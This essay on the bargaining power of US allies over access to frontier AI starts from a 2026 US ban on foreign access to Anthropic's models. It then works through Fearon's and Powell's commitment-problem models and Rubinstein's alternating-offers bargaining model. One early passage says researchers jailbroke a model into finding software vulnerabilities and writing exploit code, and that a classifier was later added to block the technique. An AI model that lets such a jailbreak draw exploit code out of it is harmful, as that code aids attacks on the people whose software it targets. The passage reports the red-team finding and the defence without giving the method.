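# Credible outside options as the source of a declining ally's bargaining power

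## Why allies fear losing bargaining power to an AI leader

In June 2026 the United States government barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from the two newest models of Anthropic, an American AI company, for 18 days. The ban was a practical case of an old problem in the theory of bargaining between states, which is what a country can still obtain from a friendly partner whose power is outgrowing its own. Governments in Europe, Asia and Canada depend on a handful of American firms for the most capable AI, and the ban showed them that a letter from one US department could end their access.

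### The cut-off and its reversal

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company started Project Glasswing to give roughly 50 organisations an early version, instead of selling it openly, so that they could repair their own systems first. Those organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. These included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times list cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

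The ban came less than two weeks after that extension. On 9 June Anthropic had released two new models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government's directive reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Earlier US export controls had covered chips and the tools for making them. This one was the first to target specific AI models, Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models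 over security risks*.

The stated reason was national security, and in particular a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can obtain.

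The US government reversed itself in steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government worked out who could have it.

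OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, met a milder version of the same treatment. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 and that the government approved each by name. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default. It released the models to the public on 9 July, after further government testing. It is disputed whether OpenAI needed permission. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies".

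### Whether allied pressure mattered

The fullest account of why the ban ended, Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), focuses on engineering. Anthropic sent staff to Washington to show that it had dealt with the jailbreak. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate. Anthropic made more, and the agency heads approved them one after another. The resulting classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, as well as dedicated staff and computing power for tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles announced the outcome on social media, Lutnick citing American leadership and Wiles citing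 "America First". Neither mentioned allies in the posts quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Allies mostly appealed to the US government. Britain sought an exemption over the first weekend, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). At the G7 summit in Evian, which opened three days after the ban, leaders raised with Lutnick a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced US models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge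 US AI models* (2026) reports that the White House replied that it had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to dealing with its security concerns.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, came closest to making a threat. He said "We won't buy any models made by these companies" if someone could switch them off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). He also warned that US firms could lose value and said that France would put more money into its own AI industry (Newsday, 2026). A week later Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, cautioned that limits on access could push Europe towards a more defensive posture (Dinzeo, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*, 2026). These warnings concern what Europeans might buy or build over several years. The press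 accounts mention no deadline, no contract that France would cancel and no countermeasure that would follow if the ban stayed.

There is no public evidence that an ally threatened a specific act of retaliation, or that such a threat led to the reversal. Allied displeasure may still have contributed. Trump said that the affair had created "tremendous liability", which The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* took as an admission that it had provoked a backlash from industry and allies, and diplomats may have objected more strongly in private. But the ban also caused problems at home that would explain its end without foreign pressure. American customers had lost the models too, and more than 170 technology executives had signed a letter against the curbs. On 19 June, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for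 Europe* (2026) predicted that access would return, partly because the order also applied to the foreign researchers on whom American labs rely to develop their next models.

Later events also fit poorly with the idea that allies had forced the government to act. In June, Anthropic had agreed in principle to give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA was not testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have and which the British government's AI testing institute had not examined before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

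The June ban may be a poor test of allied bargaining power. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials wanted to stop a model they thought unsafe, and that the ban applied to foreigners because export control was the only legal tool available. If so, Washington was not demanding anything from its allies that they could have resisted. This reading is plausible, since Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive that the goal was to take the models offline. But it offers allies limited comfort, because they lost access for reasons that had nothing to do with them and had no way to get it back sooner.

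### The parties and what allies want

An AI leader is the state whose firms hold the most capable AI and whose lead is likely to grow, which at present is the United States. A declining ally is a friendly state whose power relative to the leader is likely to fall, even if it grows richer. Many candidates are middle powers such as Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UK, which have economic or technological weight but no leading AI developer. The gap between the United States and its allies is already large. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5%, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Mistral, France's leading AI firm, was in talks in June to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House Anthropic block set to dominate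 G7*.

These countries most immediately want assured access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They had access on 11 June, but it was not assured. They need it to defend against cyberattacks, because whoever has the best model can be the first to find security flaws in a bank's or a power company's software. In the longer term, they need it so that their industries don't have to compete with American firms that use better tools. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and spoke of the "model risk" in relying on a single provider.

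Allies also want security guarantees, which include promises of military protection and the intelligence and technology that make those promises worth having. AI is becoming part of that package. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said after the June ban that the most capable models now go into drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity. AI and security are also hard to separate in negotiations. Leicht's essay *Cut Off*, written before the ban, observes that the Trump administration uses American leverage in one area to win concessions in another, for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. An ally that starts a dispute over models may therefore find that it spreads to defence.

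Allies also want a say over how powerful AI is used, including which models reach the public, after what tests, and who may turn them off. In June, one company and a few US agencies settled those matters between themselves. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) pointed out that Brussels had to go through the White House to get an American company's product. Macron called for democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for "broad and inclusive" access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) judges that the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships to shared decision-making of this kind.

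### Why the allies' position may get worse

How much an ally loses when the leader cuts it off depends on what else it can use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". These alternatives include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. In June the premium was small for most purposes. AI Frontiers argued that Europe could absorb the loss of Fable 5 because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and still on sale, open models were only months behind, and European administrations had not yet built much on American AI. The harm would grow if restrictions lasted and the gap widened. Winter-Levy et al. describe a world of that kind, with fast progress and a large premium, in which the United States has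 the means and motive to ration its best systems.

Leicht gives reasons to expect rationing even without a hostile government. More capable models are more dangerous in the wrong hands, and selling freely makes it easy for rivals to train cheaper copies on a model's outputs (distillation). The third reason is the cost of computing. An ordinary software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, so a large market has bargaining power because of its size. But a frontier model uses scarce chips for every answer, and a developer short of chips can sell the same capacity to somebody else. This weakens the leverage Macron tried to use, a refusal to buy.

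The decline is a forecast and could be wrong. AI Frontiers considered a significantly wider gap unlikely in the near term, and Axios reported at the end of June that China was moving closer to a competitor to Mythos while continuing to release strong open-weight models. If alternatives keep pace, allies lose little if the leader refuses them access. Leicht argues, however, that it does not help a country to get this year's best model cheaply next year if its competitors and attackers will have the next one by then. That seems right for cyberdefence, where being second-best can mean being broken into, but less obviously right for most office work.

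### Outside options, threats and promises

Four terms from bargaining theory describe the allies' difficulty, and the example of a restaurant cook can illustrate all of them. The cook earns 3,000 a month and is worth 4,000 to the owner. A restaurant across the street offers 3,300. That offer is the cook's outside option, which is what a party gets if it ends the negotiation and goes elsewhere.

The cook now asks the owner for 3,300 and threatens to leave otherwise. The threat is credible, meaning that the cook would prefer to carry it out if refused, because the restaurant across the street would pay 3,300 and this one pays 3,000. The owner does better to pay. If the other restaurant had offered only 2,700, the cook could make the same threat but would stay after a refusal. The threat would then be a bluff, and an owner who knew about the lower offer would have no reason to pay more.

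Suppose the restaurant also has an apprentice who will be able to cook most of the menu by next year. By then the restaurant across the street will have filled its vacancy. The owner promises the cook 3,300 for the next five years. The cook likes the kitchen and would gladly stay on those terms, and the owner would still profit. But next year the owner could cut the wage to 2,500, and the cook would have no other job to go to. A cook who foresees this takes the other job today, and both end up worse off than if the owner had kept the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. The cook could ask for a written contract and enforce it in court, but no court can reliably make a powerful state keep its word to a weaker one.

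An ally's bargaining power declines as the AI leader's lead grows. The political scientist Robert Powell formally modeled this kind of situation. In his model, the rising side concedes only as much as the declining side's ability to harm it now requires, regardless of goodwill or past service.

An ally's threat works only if the ally would carry it out and the leader would mind. Macron's warning was easier to believe while other models were nearly as good, because France could have stopped buying from Anthropic without losing much. But it was not very frightening, since a developer short of chips could do without the French orders.

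Three options might meet that test. An ally could align with China, taking its AI and perhaps its political direction from the leader's main rival. It could build its own frontier models, alone or with others, as Macron's promise of money for French AI faintly suggested. Or it could withhold inputs the leader needs, such as the chip-making machines of the Dutch firm ASML. But Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* reports that when a US bill threatened ASML's business, the Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby in Washington rather than apply pressure. The bargaining power each option gives depends on whether an ally could carry it out and would do so if refused, how much it would hurt both sides, and whether any gains would last once the leader no longer had to fear the threat.

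## Why a rising state pays only for a threat

The theory that explains the allies' position comes from the study of war. War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division would nearly always leave each better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why governments that know this still fight, and gave two main answers. A government may misrepresent its strength or resolve to get better terms, and the other side then misjudges it. Or the two sides may understand each other perfectly but face a commitment problem, like the cook and the restaurant owner. Fearon worked out how this problem affects two states when one is growing stronger. Between 1999 and 2006, Robert Powell developed the argument and showed that it also covers coups, civil wars and quarrels between political parties. This wider version can be applied to a dispute between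 allies.

### Fearon's rising state

In Fearon's model, two states divide a pie of size 1 in every period. The pie can be territory or anything else both want. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war decides every later division. The rising state's chance of winning increases once, after the first period, and then stays constant. Both states know all this in advance.

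A pie next period is worth only a fraction of a pie today, and the discount factor, δ, is that fraction. If a period is a year and δ is 0.9, next year's pie is worth 0.9 today and the following year's is worth 0.81. A whole pie every year forever, starting today, is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, and the declining state's losses from a war would equal 1, the value of a whole year's pie. Fighting gives it an even chance of winning everything. That chance is worth 5, so fighting is worth 4 after subtracting the losses. If the balance of power never changed, the rising state could keep the peace by leaving the declining state 0.4 a year, because 0.4 a year forever is also worth 4.

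Now suppose the rising state's chance of winning will go up to 80% next year. From then on, fighting would bring the declining state only 2 − 1 = 1. It would then accept 0.1 a year, so the rising state would demand the other 0.9. To prevent a war now, the rising state can offer at most all of this year's pie. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the declining state, and war is worth 4, so it fights. Both states would have preferred a permanent split of 0.55 for the rising state and 0.45 for the declining one, worth 5.5 and 4.5 to them, against at most 5 and 4 from war. But the rising state would have broken that agreement within a year.

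Fearon's general condition for war is

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

where p1 and p2 are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is what war costs the declining state. With the numbers above, any rise from 50% to more than about 57% leads to war.

Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other state has grown stronger, not because it expects an invasion. His example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the oil market could have dictated terms to countries that needed oil. The rising state takes more after the shift simply because it can, even if it has no bad intentions, and both sides can see this coming. The reasoning therefore applies to allies. Japan or the Netherlands has no reason to fear an American attack, but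 either might reasonably expect worse terms from a United States that needs it less.

### Powell's general condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same structure in several models that seemed to have little in common. In each model, the parties divide a stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Each party can use some form of power to secure a share, but doing so wastes part of the total, and the amount each party can secure changes over time.

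Powell's central quantity is the lock-in payoff, M, the total value a party can secure by using its power now, whatever the other side does. M1 is the AI leader's lock-in payoff and M2 is the ally's. B is the value of everything there is to divide, now and later, so B = 1/(1 − δ).

At time t the leader has to give the ally at least M2(t), or the ally will do better by using its power. The leader's own future strength limits what it can promise. Next year it will be able to secure M1(t+1), and it will not accept less. The most it can credibly offer today is therefore

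1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]

The 1 is all of today's pie. The bracket is what remains of all future pies after the leader takes what it could secure anyway, and δ discounts this because it starts next year. The ally would have no reason to believe a promise of more, because keeping it would require the leader to accept less than M1(t+1).

The bargain fails if the ally's lock-in payoff is larger than this maximum. Since 1 + δB is the same as B, the condition for failure can also take the form

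M2(t) + δM1(t+1) > B

In other words, what the ally can secure today and what the leader can secure from tomorrow add up to more than there is. Subtracting M1(t) from both sides gives the inefficiency condition in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006):

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side measures how much the leader's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus that a rupture would waste, which is the difference between what there is to divide and what the partners could secure separately. Bargaining breaks down when the leader's power grows by more than this surplus in a single period. The more the partners would lose by separating, the larger the shift they can survive.

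M1(t) appears on both sides and cancels. If the other quantities stay the same, whether the bargain fails therefore depends on how strong the leader will be next year, not on how strong it is today.

### Options that last and options that fade

If an ally's outside option would bring it 0.4 every year, its lock-in payoff is 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. If the benefit starts at 0.4 but halves every year, the payoff is 0.4/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.73. The lasting option is therefore worth more than five times as much, although both bring the same benefit in the first year. The benefit might decline like this if the ally's new partner lost interest, or if the leader found ways around what the ally had done.

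The higher the leader's lock-in payoff will be next year, the less it can promise now. If that payoff will be 6, the leader can promise up to 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 4.6. If the payoff will be 9, because the leader will be able to take nearly everything without the ally's consent, it can promise at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 1.9.

| The ally's option | Worth today | Leader's payoff next year is 6 (can promise 4.6) | Leader's payoff next year is 9 (can promise 1.9) |
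|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 every year | 4 | Ally stays and gets 4 | Ally leaves |
| 0.4, halving every year | 0.73 | Ally stays and gets 0.73 | Ally stays and gets 0.73 |

The table assumes that the leader pays no more than it must. With slow growth, the leader can match either option, so the ally stays. With fast growth, the leader can still match the fading option, which is worth little, but it cannot match the lasting one, so an ally with the lasting option leaves. That ally is no worse off for having the better option, since it gets 4 by leaving. But if the leader could secure 5 on its own today, the two would end up with a total of 9 instead of 10.

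The leader might give the ally much less than 4.6, which is the most it could promise without contradicting its own interests next year. In Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a later survey chapter, the rising party makes all the offers. Next year it will give the ally only what the ally's option is worth by then, so the rest of the 4 that the ally could get by leaving now has to come out of this year's pie, which has size 1. Suppose the ally could still leave next year, for a payoff of 3.8. That is worth 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 today, so the leader has to add 0.58 now to bring the total to 4, which it can do. But if the chance to leave disappeared after this year, the full 4 would have to come out of this year's pie, which is too small, and the ally would leave.

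To earn 4, the ally needs both benefits that last after it leaves and a continuing chance to leave. A country that could join another technology partnership this year, but not next year, has the benefits without the continuing chance. Its partner may want to keep it but be unable to make a believable offer. The fading option avoids this problem because the leader can give the ally 0.73 immediately out of a single year's pie, so the ally does not have to trust any promise.

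### How far the word "only" holds

The ally gets at least M2 in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour. Whether the leader pays more than M2 depends on who makes the offers.

In Fearon's model, the rising state makes every demand, so it can hold the declining state to terms no better than fighting and keep everything saved by avoiding war. In Powell's 1999 model of preventive war, summarised in the 2004 article, the declining state makes the offers, so it can instead hold the rising state to the least it would accept rather than fight.

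Suppose again that the leader could secure 5 on its own today and 6 from next year. An ally that made all the offers could demand the whole of this year's pie and then leave the leader exactly 6. The leader would accept, since 6 next year is worth 5.4 today, more than the 5 it could secure now. The ally would get 4.6, whether its own option lasts or fades. If the leader made the offers instead, the ally would get 4 with the lasting option and 0.73 with the fading one. An ally with a poor option would therefore gain far more from the right to make the offers than from a somewhat better option.

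Allies seldom have the right to set the terms. In June the US government issued a directive and Britain asked for an exemption, which is close to Fearon's arrangement. When the two sides take turns making offers, the result usually lies between the terms each would set alone. The claim that a rising state pays only for a threat is therefore a reasonable approximation when that state can set terms and wait for the answer, but it doesn't follow from the ally's weakness alone.

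In these models, the ally never has to use its outside option or even mention it. Both sides know what the ally could do, so the leader offers enough to prevent it. The absence of public threats in June therefore does not prove that allies had no bargaining power. If they had a lot of it, though, one would expect their terms to reflect it, yet Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 than the American companies did.

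The models leave out friendship and gratitude. A leading state may still help an ally for its own reasons. The United States, for instance, might give an ally's banks a security tool so that an attack on them doesn't spread to American banks. The ally needs no threat to get such help, but the help lasts only as long as those reasons do, and the ally cannot use it to get anything more.

### Who pays, and when

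Fearon's model shows why the rising state has to make concessions even though its future is better, provided the shift in power is small enough for peace to survive. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50% to 55%, with the same costs as before. From next year, fighting would be worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 to the declining state, so the rising state will leave it 0.35 a year. But fighting this year is worth 4, so to make up the difference, the rising state has to hand over 4 − 0.9 × 3.5 = 0.85 of this year's pie.

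The rising state therefore keeps 0.15 this year and 0.65 in every later year. If its power were not about to grow, it could keep 0.6 from the start. The declining state knows its position will get worse and wants compensation while it can still demand it. The rising state agrees because peace gives it time to grow. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the standard models thus predict that rising states will avoid war. They regard this as a weakness of the models, since Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

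After the shift in power, the declining state makes the concessions instead of the rising one. It accepts less than it used to have because resisting would leave it with even less. Britain's retreat from the Western Hemisphere in the nineteenth century, as the United States grew stronger, fits this pattern.

An ally of an AI leader should get its best terms early. If the American lead is about to grow, and an ally has a good outside option that it will later lose, the United States should be unusually generous to it now. Little that happened in June looked like such generosity. The allies' options may have been poor, or officials may not have considered them.

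### When the option is not a war

So far the ally's power has mostly been the power to fight, which no American ally would consider using against the United States, but Powell intended the argument to cover other kinds of power too. *The Inefficient Use of Power* begins by listing lawsuits, strikes and economic sanctions alongside revolutions and wars, and describes power as military, economic, legal or more broadly political. In the later chapter, M2 is the value of the ally's outside option, which can be any of these types. Using the option must end the bargaining and leave the two sides with less in total than an agreement would.

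The inefficiency condition therefore still applies, but M2 is harder to calculate. In the models of war, the winner eliminates the loser and collects all the benefits that survive, so nobody is left to take them away. When an ally leaves a partnership, the leader survives and keeps growing, and it can use its new strength against whatever the ally has secured. The leader might impose sanctions or offer the ally's new partners a better deal.

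American state politics offers a closer parallel than war. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo studied parties that rarely govern but happen to be in office. Such a party knows that its opponents will soon return and reverse its policies. It can protect those policies with procedures that are hard to change, even though rigid procedures make government work less well. The parallel is closer because the opponents survive, as the leader does when an ally leaves. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items, in states where their political position was weak. Powell considers such findings the strongest statistical support for the theory, but warns that they may not carry over to places with weak institutions. A few seats can shift a great deal of power in a legislature because its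 rules give so much to the majority, and relations between states have few such rules.

De Figueiredo's model assumes that opponents cannot overturn a protected policy. The later chapter contains a small model in which they can, at a loss. One party claims the whole pie in the first period and spends resources to lock in that division. If its rival comes to power in the second period, the rival can take back a share s but loses a fraction 2ks² of the pie, where k measures how difficult the reversal is. Because the loss grows with the square of the share taken back, the rival stops at s = 1/(4k), beyond which it would lose more than it gained from each further slice.

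If k is 1, the rival takes back a quarter of the pie, uses up an eighth of the pie in doing so, and leaves the first party with three quarters. If k is 0.5, it takes back half. If k is 0.25 or less, it takes back everything and the lock-in has achieved nothing. An ally can likewise ask how much the leader would have to give up to undo the result of any option the ally has. If the ally moves its public services from American models to open-weight ones on its own computers, the software will keep working whatever the leader does, but the leader could still stop the ally from buying new chips.

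A lock-in payoff is what a party can secure whatever the other side does. The ally therefore has to subtract the damage the leader would likely do when it values its option to leave. If leaving would bring it 0.4 in the first year, but the leader could halve the benefit every year after that, the option is worth 0.73. An ally that ignored this damage and valued the option at 4 would ask for too much, and might then leave and regret it.

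In the models of war, a faster shift in power makes a rupture more likely, because the declining side wants to act while it can. War secures that side's share against the other side's future strength, but exit doesn't protect an ally in the same way, since a leader that will be much stronger next year will also be better able to spoil the ally's alternative. Fast growth then reduces M2(t) as well as raising M1(t+1), so the ally has less reason to leave and the leader can keep it with smaller concessions. A rapidly growing AI lead could therefore produce small concessions to allies more often than departures.

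What an ally would gain by leaving can differ from what the leader would lose. Suppose the ally could get 0.73 elsewhere and the leader could secure 5 without the ally. If the leader gives the ally 0.73 to stay, it keeps 9.27, so it would lose 4.27 if the ally left. The leader would be willing to give much more than 0.73, but it doesn't need to if it makes the offers. An ally that tells the leader how much it would suffer is therefore using the wrong figure, because the leader's offer depends on what the ally would get elsewhere and whether it would really go.

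Powell acknowledges that the models are also limited to two parties, although a third party that changes sides could greatly alter the balance between the other two. An ally that moved towards China would end a partnership and strengthen the leader's main rival, and the leader's own lock-in payoff could fall. Some evidence comes from civil wars. Fearon and David Laitin studied 30 cases chosen at random from 139 and found that wars tended to end when foreign support for one side changed.

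### How fast power would have to shift

The inefficiency condition requires a large shift in power. In his 1999 book, Powell suggested that differences in economic growth rates were too small to cause wars in this way, though he admitted that such simple models are hard to match with real figures. The size of the shift required depends heavily on how one counts the losses from war. In the earlier example, a rise of seven percentage points was enough because the declining state lost only one year's pie by fighting. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction d of all the benefits. Patient states then fight if the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is larger than d. If war destroys a fifth of all the benefits, that chance must rise by more than 25 percentage points. The declining state can also resist the shift by spending more of its income on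 arms.

AI might produce a shift of that size. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one country develops superintelligence, and sees a significant risk that another would attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. It finds that reassurance is hardest if adversaries are very confident that the advantage is coming and that Washington would want to use it against them, but it considers continuing uncertainty more realistic. Both works are about rivals, whereas an ally usually has more to lose from a break and has no military option worth considering, so its M2 is lower and the surplus is larger. A shift that would push two rivals into war might leave an alliance intact, but with terms that gradually worsen for the ally.

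Other scholars doubt that the shift itself is beyond negotiation. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state would not give up some of the sources of its future strength, as states have done by withdrawing troops or limiting their weapons. In a two-period model where the parties can divide those sources as well as the good in dispute, war never occurs, however large the shift would have been. War becomes possible again if third parties or domestic politics interfere, or if power is hard to transfer. An AI lead may be hard to transfer because it depends partly on the skills of people in private companies. The United States would also have to consider what China might gain if the United States held back.

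Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro go further and argue that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they attribute such wars to uncertainty about whether a state is secretly trying to shift the balance of power. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration ordered in the mistaken belief that Iraq had a nuclear programme.

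These criticisms concern the conditions under which bargaining breaks down. The minimum payment still applies, because an ally that can secure 4 by leaving will refuse 3. An ally whose option is worth 0.73 will still get little more than that from a leader that makes the offers, whether or not a rupture was likely.

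## How exit, delay and punishment change a bargain

Negotiators often answer a poor offer with a counter-offer. An ally that can do this may do well without an outside option, and a modest option may add nothing to its share. What each side receives during the negotiations then becomes important.

### Taking turns

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein 1982) set out what became the standard model of haggling. Two parties have to divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or rejects it. Whoever rejects a proposal makes the next one, and this can go on forever. Each round of delay makes the pie worth less to both.

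Suppose the leader and the ally are dividing a pie worth 100, each round of delay reduces its value by a tenth, and the leader proposes first. If the ally refuses, it becomes the proposer in the next round, with the same prospects the leader has now. Call the proposer's share x. By refusing, the ally could get x one round later, which is worth 0.9x today. The leader therefore has to offer 0.9x and keeps the rest, so x = 100 − 0.9x, which makes x about 52.6. The ally accepts the other 47.4 at once. It gets nearly half even though it has no outside option, because delay would hurt the leader too.

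Rubinstein proved that no other division is possible if neither side believes threats that the other would not carry out. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a shorter proof by the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let m be the least the leader can get when it proposes, and M the most the ally can get when the ally proposes. An ally that refuses can get at most M a round later, so the leader is sure of at least 100 − 0.9M. A leader that refuses is sure of at least m a round later, so M is at most 100 − 0.9m. Combining the two gives m ≥ 10 + 0.81m, so m is at least 52.6. The same reasoning with least and most swapped shows that the leader can get at most 52.6.

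The first proposer's advantage shrinks as the rounds get shorter. If the two sides can exchange offers every day and are equally patient, each gets very nearly 50. Otherwise, the more patient side gets more. If the ally discounts the future at 10% a year and the leader at 5%, the leader gets two thirds. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, thinks differences in patience help explain why rich countries often get better terms than poor ones in trade talks. An ally whose banks had just lost their best security tool would also be impatient for a deal.

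These shares depend on how delay reduces what the parties get. If each round costs them a fixed sum instead of a fraction of the pie, the party with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of it, even when the two costs are almost the same. Few real negotiations end in such an unequal split. The examples below assume short rounds and equal patience, so two parties with no alternatives would get 50 each.

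### When an offer from elsewhere matters

Suppose the ally now has an outside option worth 30 and the leader has none. One common guess is that the two will split the difference. The ally would get the 30 it could have anyway plus half of the other 70, for a total of 65. With an option worth 60, the same rule would give it 80.

The alternating-offers model produces a different result if the ally may leave whenever it has just refused an offer. Suppose the ally would get 50 without an outside option. An option worth 30 does not change that share. If the ally demands 65 and the leader refuses, the ally can either continue talks that will bring it 50 or leave for 30. The leader knows the ally will stay, so the ally still gets 50. If the option is worth 60, the ally would leave rather than accept 50, so the leader has to offer 60. The leader need not offer more, because an ally offered 60 gains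 nothing by leaving.

Under the outside option principle, a party's outside option affects the bargain only if it is better than the deal the party would get anyway, and the party then gets what the option is worth. If both sides have options better than the deal they would otherwise reach, they part without a deal.

Under this principle too, the harm an ally's departure would do to the leader does not by itself get the ally better terms. Muthoo's example is a thief who has stolen a million dollars and a corrupt policeman who catches him. The policeman can threaten to report the thief, who might then go to prison for years, but the policeman would get no bribe if he did. The two therefore split the money equally, however long the sentence. An ally that would ruin itself by leaving is in the policeman's position, even if its departure would also badly damage the leader.

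The result depends on when the ally can leave. In the version above, it must first refuse an offer, so the leader always has a last chance to keep it. Shaked studied a version in which a party can leave immediately after the other side rejects its proposal, as a trader on the telephone might hang up. That version has several possible outcomes, and in some of them the other side believes that an offer is final and gives way. An ally that wanted to change its AI suppliers would usually need new contracts and budgets, and perhaps a vote in parliament. The leader could make a better offer in the meantime, so the first version seems the better guide.

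Splitting the difference is the right rule when talks may collapse without either side choosing to end them. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model in which delay makes a deal worth less to both sides with one in which each refusal carries a risk of breakdown. An election or a spying scandal, for example, could end talks between governments. If a collapse would leave the ally with 30 and the leader with nothing, the ally has less to fear from each refusal. It doesn't have to persuade anyone that it would leave, because the talks may end without its choosing. If this risk matters far more than impatience, the ally gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. If the chance of a collapse is 10% a year and a year's delay also makes a deal worth 10% less to each side, only half of the 30 counts. The ally then gets 15 plus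 half of the remaining 85, or 57.5.

### What people do in experiments

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested in the laboratory the principle that an outside option affects a bargain only if the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. Economists at the time often assumed instead that bargainers split the difference, starting from what their outside options were worth. In the experiment, the newer prediction did well against the older one.

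However, a fairness norm could produce some of the same results. When both sides are equally patient and the option is small, the principle predicts an even split, which many people also think is fair. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) examined how strongly this norm affects bargaining. Subjects did a repetitive task, and their performance determined how much each would receive if the pair failed to agree. In some pairs, each person made one demand, at the same time as the other. Other pairs could exchange as many proposals as they liked before a deadline.

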